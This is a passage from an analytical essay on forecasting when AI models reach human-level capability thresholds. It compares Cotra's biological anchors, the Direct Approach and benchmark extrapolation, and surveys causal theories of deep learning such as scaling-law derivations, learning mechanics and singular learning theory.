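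The compute estimate also depends on the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the network with 250 trillion parameters would need about 75 times as much compute as in the table. But the finding behind that ratio also reduced the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a 2022 follow-up to Finnveden's post, estimated from the published charts that 10^25 operations could now match what would have taken 10^27 under the earlier law. Better training methods therefore raise the estimate if the size of the network is based on the brain, and lower it if the target is a score.

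Cotra also considered other anchors, such as all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. She then forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford the training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

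### Does the brain tell us anything?

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computation in a brain is very weak evidence of how much a machine would need, because that depends on the machine's design. Nobody could have worked out how much fuel an aeroplane burns from the energy a pigeon uses in flight. He thought nobody could know the requirement for human-level AI until they were close to being able to build it.

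His objection is easier to assess if we separate the four meanings of "learnable". At most, the brain shows that human work is expressible in some system of about that size. It doesn't show that a smaller system would fail, or that gradient descent would find the right weights in a transformer of the same size. The 57-parameter network that learned ten-digit addition shows how much the size needed can depend on the design.

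Defenders of Cotra's estimate replied that it was still useful as a soft upper bound, because AI would arrive sooner if researchers found a better method than scaling up the networks of 2020. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that people who don't know how to build a mind might also need far more computation than biology did, so the estimate could be too low as well as too high, which makes it a weak upper bound. Cotra's own figures, he said, were already about ten trillion times the single-brain figure that earlier forecasters had used.

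In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander returned to the debate he had reviewed four years earlier. He thinks Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress driven by compute, and he does not think the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s even if deep learning was slow to produce results, because people would then look for something better. That now seems right to Alexander, who no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

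Alexander blames the late date mainly on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for the same result. She based that estimate largely on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. She also warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

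According to figures that Alexander takes from an analysis by John Crox, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. With this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

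Correcting the growth rate changes the predicted date, but it doesn't show that the brain was a good guide to the compute required. Alexander notes that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or the result was luck.

### How much text gives a model away

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method that does not involve the brain, now known as the Direct Approach. They assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model must be at least as competent as that person. The reverse is not true, since a program can be excellent at Go while playing moves no human would. Imitating people may therefore be harder than matching their performance, so the compute needed for imitation gives an upper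 bound on the compute needed for human-level work.

They connect imitation to loss. The excess loss, L − E, measures how far a model's predictions are from the real distribution of human text. It is also the average amount of evidence per token that a perfect judge gets when deciding whether a person or the model wrote a text. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. The number of tokens the judge has to read is therefore roughly

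k = 2.2 × s / (L − E)

Here s is the slowdown factor, or how many times as much text a human judge needs as a perfect one. For Chinchilla, L − E is 0.246 with the original constants. A perfect judge would need about nine tokens to recognise its writing, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 450.

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess to illustrate how to choose k. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster, because most games end well before that. For scientific papers, k might be the length of a paper.

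The calculation also works in reverse. For k to reach 10,000 tokens with a slowdown of 50, L − E has to fall to 0.011. With the original constants, the way to reach that value with the least computation is to train a network of about 280 trillion parameters on about 1.8 × 10^17 tokens, which takes 3 × 10^32 operations. The table compares this with the result from the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published a year later.

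| Tokens the judge needs | Operations, original constants | Operations, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 100,000 | 10^39 | 7 × 10^35 |

The correction changed Chinchilla's predicted loss by less than 0.04, but it cut the figure for 10,000 tokens by a factor of nearly 180. Small errors in the fitted exponents produce very large errors in the estimate when the formula is extended this far beyond the runs used to fit it.

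The choice of k matters even more. Asking for ten times as much convincing text multiplies the compute by more than three million with the original constants, and nobody knows how much text would show that a model can do a scientist's job. Barnett and Besiroglu collected guesses from the staff of Epoch AI. The middle 70% of the guesses ran from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for k, and from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown. The resulting forecast gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust it to reflect that transformative AI did not exist.

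Barnett and Besiroglu see testability as the main advantage of their method. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, which would measure the slowdown. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the forecasts with the compute that programs actually needed. Barnett and Besiroglu had run none of these tests when they published, and they called their estimate highly speculative. Epoch AI later used the method to forecast dates in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which cautions that the output does not represent its authors' overall view.

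Even with good values for k and s, the bound covers only work that appears in the text. A convincing scientific paper could report an experiment that never took place. To replace the scientist, a model would also have to run the experiment and respond to the results, and most training text leaves those steps out.

### Extending GPT-3's scores

Finnveden's own forecast used the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible performance. He plotted the scores against loss, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which favoured the small ones. He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores, then used Kaplan's scaling law to estimate the compute needed to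 reach each loss.

Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose quickly, while scores on a set of questions that people had written to fool language models had barely begun to improve. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and more likely than not no more than 100,000 to a million times. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so that means at least 3 × 10^26 and probably no more than about 3 × 10^29. He thought better software might reduce this by about a factor of ten, even after allowing for problems such as a shortage of data.

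Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores on these tests to be more than good enough to automate customer service, scheduling and routine coding, but probably not most economic activity. He warned that models often solve benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns, and that none of these tests measured long-term planning or original science.

He also used the scores to check Cotra's estimate. Her method assumes that tasks with long and short horizons require about the same number of parameters and differ only in how much training they take. If so, the size at which models master short language tasks should be close to the size needed for human-level work in general. His curves approached perfect scores near Cotra's median size, which he took as some evidence for her estimate. But he was unsure whether effective horizon length was a coherent idea, and both estimates relied on the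 same kind of scaling law.

### The record up to December 2026

Models now do a large share of the work in at least one demanding job. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing that work. Claude itself directs a much smaller share of the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company is unusually well placed to use its own models.

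The training runs behind such models were smaller than many people had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, some of them far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he said these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. OpenAI had also stopped making each model so much larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations in pretraining if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models.

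backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. But the figure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Anthropic's engineers may rely on those models, so we can't assume that a run below 10^26 produced the 90% figure.

The count also leaves out work done before the final run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, quotes Kaplan as saying that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and produce synthetic training data.

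The figure of 10^26 can't be compared directly with the table of Cotra's method, which assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is close to the 10^29 operations for a network of 250 trillion parameters with a horizon of one token. At Cotra's assumed rate of 1.3 times a year, the run is equivalent to only about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 200 times fewer than 10^29. The conversion is uncertain because researchers measure algorithmic progress on tasks that both old and new models can do, and the gain may be different for work that no model could do in 2020.

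The evidence on size is a little clearer. With 10^26 operations, a developer could train a network of 250 trillion parameters, the middle of Cotra's range, on only about 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of what GPT-3 received. Most of the Claude models of 2026 must therefore be much smaller than that, at least if we count only the parameters that each token uses, since some networks send each token through only a fraction of their weights. These models did not need 250 trillion parameters to do what they can do, although 300 billion, the bottom of her range, remains quite possible.

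Long horizons may also have mattered less than the table suggests. Alexander reports that models can do many tasks that take people hours and are approaching tasks that take a day. For a horizon of one day, the middle row of the table gives 3 × 10^34 operations, nearly half a million times as many as a 2026 run of 10^26, even after adjusting for progress at the faster rate. However, a task's length can differ from its effective horizon. A programmer may spend a day on a feature but get feedback from tests every few minutes, and a model can learn many of the steps separately. A day spent deciding which product to build gives no such feedback, so success at programming tasks doesn't show that the long-horizon estimate is wrong for decisions like this.

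Finnveden's forecast is easier to compare because he named some of the jobs he had in mind. He thought routine coding would be quite easy to automate once models had near-perfect benchmark scores, which he expected to take at most 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, or about a tenth of that with better software. A training run of 10^26 operations uses only about 300 times GPT-3's compute, so if the Claude models trained with less than that can do routine coding, they needed far less compute than he expected. Faster algorithmic progress could explain the gap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, such a run was equivalent to using over 200,000 times GPT-3's compute with 2020 algorithms. Finnveden also called his figure a very shaky upper bound for these jobs, and thought that enough engineering could automate some of them with models no larger than GPT-3.

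The Direct Approach has not had a comparable test. Its upper bound of 10^30 or 10^32 operations is compatible with useful models trained with 10^26, since a model can become competent long before its writing passes for a person's. Refuting the bound would require training a model with more compute than that and finding that it still could not do human-level work.

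## What a causal theory would have to contain

Cotra, Finnveden, and Barnett and Besiroglu all extrapolated patterns from existing networks to networks that nobody had built. This works only if the cause of the pattern stays the same, and a fitted curve does not identify that cause. A causal theory would identify it, so it could also predict how a threshold moves when the task, the data or the training method changes.

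### Curves and causes

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher of science James Woodward proposed a way to tell the two apart. He argued that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. In his account, a relationship is causal to the extent that it correctly predicts what would happen if we changed one factor and left alone everything that could affect the outcome by another route.

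Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far out as Earth, so its period is the square root of 5.2 cubed, or about 11.9 years. But nobody could use Kepler's rule to work out the length of a year if the Sun were four times as heavy. Newton derived the rule from gravity, and in his version the square of the period is also inversely proportional to the Sun's mass. Earth would orbit the heavier Sun in six months at the same distance.

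A curve fitted to small models' scores on ten-digit addition has the same limit as Kepler's rule. Even if it correctly predicts the size at which a model learns the task, it does not show how much that size would change if the network had half as many layers or wrote its answers starting from the last digit. To find out, a developer would have to train a new series of small models for each change.

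Some of the formulas described earlier partly pass Woodward's test. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and the amount of text, so their formula predicts the effect of changing either, but not of changing the kind of text. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues predicts how a threshold moves when a skill becomes more common, but it needs to be given the skill's frequency, which nobody can supply for ordinary skills. A theory could pass without tracking every weight, as long as it correctly predicted the effects of such changes.

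### General theories of intelligence

Some theories define learning or intelligence so broadly that they cover every task a computer could do. The oldest is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which he began in the 1960s. His ideal predictor considers every program that could have generated the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In 1978 he proved a limit on its errors when it predicts a sequence of bits:

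expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here p is the predictor's probability that the next bit is a one, q is the true probability, and the total covers the whole sequence. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347, so the predictor should be off by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times, even in an endless sequence.

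The bound gives no parameter count because the predictor has no parameters. The predictor also has unlimited computing time, and no real computer could run it. The bound therefore misses how much harder hidden parity becomes for gradient descent as the number of hidden positions grows. Going from three hidden positions among 50 to six raises the bits needed to specify them from about 14 to about 24, which raises the limit on the total error by only about 3.5. The same change multiplies the number of examples gradient descent needs by about 125,000.

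Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent, π, by how well it does in every computable environment, μ:

intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count most. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long contributes less than 10^−30 to the score, so an agent could fail completely there with almost no effect on its score. Two agents with the same score could perform differently on any particular task. The definition also depends only on what an agent does, not on its size or how it is built.

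François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. He considers a set of tasks, a required level of skill at each one, and all the curricula (sequences of training experience) that bring the system to that level. The system's intelligence is the average over tasks of

w × sum over curricula of [probability of the curriculum × G / (R + E)]

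The weight w is the value placed on reaching the required skill. G is the generalisation difficulty, which is the share of the shortest solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the best solution to its training examples. R is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and E is the relevant information it received in training, relative to the length of the solution. A system scores highly if it can handle cases very different from its training examples after starting with little knowledge and receiving little information in training.

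This is closer to the question of thresholds, because it deals with particular tasks and how a system learns them. But a system's score can be calculated only after someone has observed how much experience it needed. Chollet also deliberately left out how much computation a system uses. Two networks that start with equally relevant knowledge and learn equally well from the same examples get the same score, even if one is a thousand times larger.

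To predict when a particular network will learn ten-digit addition, a theory must describe the task, what the training data teaches, how many parameters a solution takes up, how training proceeds, and how post-training and prompting affect performance.

### Describing a task without using scores

If we call a task hard because small models fail it, we can't then use its hardness to explain why they fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this circularity by rating the demands of each question on 18 scales that don't depend on how any model performs. The team's *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this with the approach of Ruan and colleagues, who extracted hidden factors from models' scores.

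Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves (its volume), which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question that earns credit only if ten easy additions are all right would rate higher for volume than a question with one easy addition, but no higher for quantitative reasoning.

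Levels run from 0 to 5 and above, and about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each level as at the one below. A group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 3 question, and a level 4 question would take a group of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues wrote a description of every level and had GPT-4o use the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

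They then tested 15 models on these questions. For each model, they trained a simple predictor of whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a rating of how easy the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used the average of the numerical codes for the question's words.

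The table gives the chance that a predictor rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels held up best on unfamiliar material, which suggests that they capture something general about tasks. But the drop was larger for reasoning models, with the figure for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Some of the success has little to do with ability, since a predictor that used only how unusual, long and guessable the questions were still did fairly well.

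Zhou and colleagues describe their method as causal. If a question demands level 4 in some ability and the model is at level 2, they predict that the model will fail, and they can ask what would happen if its ability were higher or the demand lower. A causal theory should answer such questions, but their main experiments did not test the answers by changing one demand and keeping the others fixed. They used existing benchmark questions, in which several demands tend to rise together.

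The predictors also work only for models that have already been given the test, so they don't forecast what a larger model will do. The scales might help with that. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, and plotted ability against size for Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Someone could rate ten-digit addition on the same scales and look for the size at which each ability reaches the required level, without testing any model on addition.

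Such a forecast would not be fitted to scores from the task itself, but it would still extend curves fitted to the abilities. Those curves are rough. Ability rose much less between the two largest Llama models than between smaller ones, but these two came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. A developer who changed the training data would also not know how much the curves would shift.

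### What the data teaches

To predict that effect, a theory has to connect features of the data to what a network learns. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports several such features for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. The experiments used small transformers trained on images of handwritten characters.

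Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one character for the network to label. Since a character's label stayed the same throughout training, the network could memorise it. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters the network had never seen, with new labels that appeared only in the prompt.

Networks learned to use the prompt when the data was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a while. Having many different characters and giving the same character more than one label also helped. However, these changes often made networks worse at remembering labels from training. Networks did both well when a few characters were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in ordinary language. Recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data did not learn to use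 the prompt.

This passes Woodward's test in a limited way. The researchers changed the data while keeping the architecture fixed, and the architecture while keeping the data fixed, and both changes mattered. The results show the direction of each effect, but they don't give a formula for how bursty text has to be before a model of a given size learns from its prompt.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for b, the exponent that describes how fast average loss falls as the amount of training text, D, grows, when the model is large enough not to be the limit. The formula does not predict when a model will learn a given task.

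One derivation starts from the fact that the statistical relationship between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, n, roughly as n^−β. A model can learn this relationship only if it is stronger than the chance patterns in the training text, which shrink as D^(−1/2), where D is the amount of training text. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance over which a model can use earlier tokens, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).

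The value of seeing further back also follows a power law. As the number of earlier tokens rises, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as n^−γ. Putting in the greatest usable distance for n gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^−b, with

b = γ / (2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns of the table show what their formula implies for ten times as much text.

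| Text | β | γ | Predicted b | Increase in usable distance | Fall in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.7 times | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.4 times | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. This is an advance on a fitted exponent because the theory predicts how the exponent should change for a different kind of text. The theory also implies a threshold for how much text a model needs before it can use information from a given distance back. On TinyStories, doubling that distance should take about 3.4 times as much text.

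The prediction still depends partly on training. The researchers measured β by counting tokens, but there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ the same way, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. They argue that γ is a property of the text, since different architectures gave similar values and one large, well-trained model is enough to estimate it. The theory also assumes that a network quickly makes good use of all the tokens within its usable distance, which they expect to be false for shallow networks.

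The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can use prompts of over 100,000. More importantly for thresholds, β and γ are averages over a whole collection. Two collections could have the same β and γ, and therefore the same predicted exponent, even if one was full of sums and the other had none.

### What a solution costs

The theory must also include the number of parameters a trained network will use for a task. Counting arguments give a minimum for stored facts, and the five-parameter adder shows how small a solution can be, but neither gives this number. Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder is a better guide to what training can produce, though that network only had to add.

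In a language model, addition might require less capacity because it can share parts with other skills, such as copying digits or comparing positions. It might also require more, because the network has to recognise sums in many forms and keep them from interfering with everything else it does. No one can calculate either effect from a description of the task and the architecture.

The number of parameters needed also depends on which solution the network finds. A shortcut may use fewer parameters than carrying correctly. Many researchers think that training tends to find simple solutions, but nobody has found a general measure of simplicity that would predict which one. Solomonoff, Legg and Hutter used the length of the shortest computer program, but that is only one candidate.

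### The course of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list that measure of simplicity among the field's open problems. They are nevertheless optimistic about explaining how networks learn. They expect a theory like mechanics in physics, which they call learning mechanics, and point to five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

- researchers can solve the equations of learning exactly for some simple networks;
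- networks become easier to describe in certain limits, for example as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity;
- simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe some overall properties of training;
- researchers can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights;
- different architectures trained on different data often behave alike.

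Deep linear networks are the standard solvable example. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can't compute anything more complicated than one layer could, but its weights still affect one another as they change. With suitable starting weights, such a network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first, and the equations give when it learns each one.

Another solvable case is a network whose weights change so little in training that a linear approximation describes how those changes affect its output. Researchers can accurately predict this network's error on new examples. But its internal features stay almost fixed, while ordinary networks learn new ones, so the approximation often greatly overestimates how many examples an ordinary network needs.

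Some results also apply to ordinary networks. When training uses all the examples at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights usually rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It levels off near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, and near 400 with a learning rate of 0.005. It levels off because, on a bowl with a curvature above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. The real loss surface is not a perfect bowl, and its shape pushes the weights back towards flatter regions.

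In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, meaning that its layers have more neurons. In the most useful result for developers, theorists worked out how to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting hardly changes with width. Developers can now find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

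All of these results let researchers change a factor and predict the effect, but only on quantities such as loss, curvature and the best learning rate. Simon and colleagues say the main aim of learning mechanics is to find coarse summaries of training. None of the ten open problems they list is about when a network will learn a specific task. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities to psychology.

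They also concede that no method can yet reliably predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, though they cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. There is also still no general solvable model of networks that learn complicated functions and develop their own features, as real networks do.

Singular learning theory deals more directly with why learning happens in stages. It grew out of work by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, and Simon and colleagues think it has the same goal as learning mechanics but different tools. It describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weight settings at once and shifts its belief towards those that fit the data. After n examples, the learner prefers the region of settings with the lowest value of

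n × L + λ × ln n

L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to get close to that loss. λ is half the number of parameters if each parameter has a distinct effect, and lower if many different settings have the same effect.

For example, one region might contain a rough method of adding, while another contains a better method that lowers the average loss by 0.01 but has a learning coefficient 10 higher. With few examples, the learner uses the rough method because many more weight settings produce it. After about 9,100 examples, the lower loss outweighs that advantage and the learner switches to the better method. The switch would come later if the better method needed more precise weights, and earlier if sums were more common.

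Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for such stages in a small two-layer language model. They estimated the learning coefficient repeatedly during training and used its changes to mark the boundaries between stages. The model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and later formed the attention heads that let it continue a repeated sequence.

This gives a principled reason for a network to move from simple methods to complicated ones. But ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, so it need not switch when a Bayesian learner would. Researchers also have to estimate the learning coefficient from a network that has already found the solution. To forecast a threshold, they would have to calculate the coefficient for a solution that no network has found yet.

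### Post-training and prompting

A complete theory would take a pretrained network and predict which tasks it could do after a given amount of further training, or with a given prompt. Researchers can now fit S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning results, and can use fine-tuning to lower some thresholds enough for small models to reach them. But they can't derive the curves or the lowered thresholds from the pretrained weights.

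The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that post-training affects some abilities much more than others. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from a larger model's reasoning. A theory might therefore need separate accounts for tasks limited by knowledge and tasks limited by reasoning.

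Fine-tuning may be easier to analyse than pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes language models so slightly that the straight-line approximation nearly holds. If so, researchers might be able to calculate which abilities a few examples would bring out by measuring how each weight affects the pretrained model's answers. This calculation would require the pretrained model, so it could not predict an ability before pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, was finished. It is also unlikely to work for long reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model's own attempts determine what it learns from next.

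### Why forecasters mostly fit curves

The theories that predict the most about particular tasks use data that someone can describe completely. A researcher can define a hidden parity in one sentence and decide how often it appears. Nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text, which covers almost every subject. Text about arithmetic, for example, includes both wrong sums in children's homework and explanations of how to carry, which could teach a network very different things.

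The tasks are hard to describe too, because people group them by use. An employer sees finding the fault in a program as one task, whether the fault is a missing bracket or comes from a misunderstanding between two teams. Benchmarks have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil-service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of their other scales. A single threshold for such an exam would be an average over questions that models learn to answer for different reasons.

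Language models differ from solvable networks in having attention, many more layers, a mixture of thousands of skills and several stages of training, all of which affect one another. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to large language models will be very difficult. They hope that theories of small parts will be useful long before a complete theory exists, and the results on learning rates support this hope.

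Fitting curves takes little compute and is often good enough, as it was for MMLU with the ladder of small models. A developer who plans to use the same recipe at a larger scale doesn't need to know what would happen under a different one. Developers most need a causal theory when the recipe changes or when all the small models score zero, but such a theory is also hard to check in those cases.

But the field is partly theoretical. Proofs about depth correctly predicted how the number of layers needed to track a sequence would grow with its length. Developers can also use theory to set learning rates for models they have not yet trained, and theory now predicts at least one scaling exponent from measurements of text. Even without a full theory, researchers can establish causes by experiment, as Huang and colleagues and Michaud and colleagues did by changing the training data.

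Researchers have not yet combined these pieces to forecast when a model will learn a task that people do in ordinary life. The experiment with five parities probably came closest, and it worked partly because the researchers had designed the tasks themselves.

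## Whether such a theory is possible in principle

A causal theory of thresholds could be possible even though nobody has yet built one. The case for thinking so rests on four premises:

1. Facts settled before training starts fix the probability that a model will learn the task.
2. Researchers can measure those facts for less than it costs to train the model.
3. A usable rule leads from those facts to the threshold.
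4. Size is a stable quantity in which to state the answer.

### Whether a named task is a single ability

Training a model means running a computer program whose code, data and seed determine the final weights, apart from the effects of small rounding differences in the hardware. The share of seeds with which the model learns the task is therefore fixed before the run begins, even if nobody knows it. This assumes that developers keep to their plan, because changing the data halfway through changes the training regime.

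The premise is weaker when a task is described in ordinary words, because the words may not refer to a single ability. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei said that models had reached the human range at different times on different tasks. He thought they might already be better than people at writing a page without the letter E, yet they made silly mistakes when proving fairly simple theorems. He concluded that intelligence "isn't a spectrum". If he is right, no single threshold separates models that can reason from models that can't.

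A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting the score on a defined test, such as 500 programs that each contain one known fault. The score is well defined even if the test mixes several skills, but the threshold may then depend heavily on the pass mark. Suppose models learn to find 400 of the faults at a billion parameters and the other 100 at 100 billion. The threshold is a billion parameters if the pass mark is 75%, and 100 billion if it is 85%. Forecasting each skill separately would avoid this dependence on the pass mark, if someone could identify the skills.

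Neither approach covers abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone gives a model the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. A theory of thresholds could predict when a model would pass a given test, but only after someone had thought of the test.

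### What nobody can compute

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. K stands for this kind of quantity in the formulas of Solomonoff and of Legg and Hutter, and no program can compute it for every string.

Suppose a program a million bits long could compute the complexity of any string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Someone could add a few lines to make it go through all possible strings in order and print the first with a complexity above two million bits. The extended program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

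If a threshold depended on the length of the shortest solution to a task, no general method could calculate it. But gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest solution, as hidden parity shows. A theory needs to account for which solutions training reaches, and researchers can study that by experiment.

The impossibility hardly matters for arbitrary facts. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so counting the bits, as in the earlier register example, is nearly always about right.

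Measuring how often the training text uses a skill is a more practical difficulty. In the hypothetical case worked out earlier for the quantization model, a network with 10 billion parameters could only just learn a skill that helps with one prediction in 810,000. Estimating that frequency to within about 10% would require finding around 100 uses, which means checking about 81 million tokens. That is roughly 60 million words, or 4,000 hours of reading for one person. A developer could afford this, and an existing model could do much of the reading if it could recognise the skill, but knowing what to look for is harder.

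### Processes with no shortcut

Even with all the measurements, there might be no quick way to calculate a threshold from them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, suggested that many natural processes are computationally irreducible. As Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, there is no faster way to find the state of such a system after a million steps than to work through every step. Nobody knows whether training is like this, but if it is, predicting its outcome could take as much computation as training the model.

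Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether people can still predict something useful about such systems. They used Wolfram's own examples, in which each cell in a row is either on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. For each rule, they looked for another rule that correctly predicts the behaviour of blocks of cells while ignoring some of the detail inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256.

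Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But suppose an observer divides the row into groups of three cells, looks only at every third step, and records only whether all three cells in a group are on. The groups then follow a simple rule, in which a group stays on only if it and both its neighbours were on. An isolated run of ten such groups shrinks to eight, then six, and is gone by the fifth observation.

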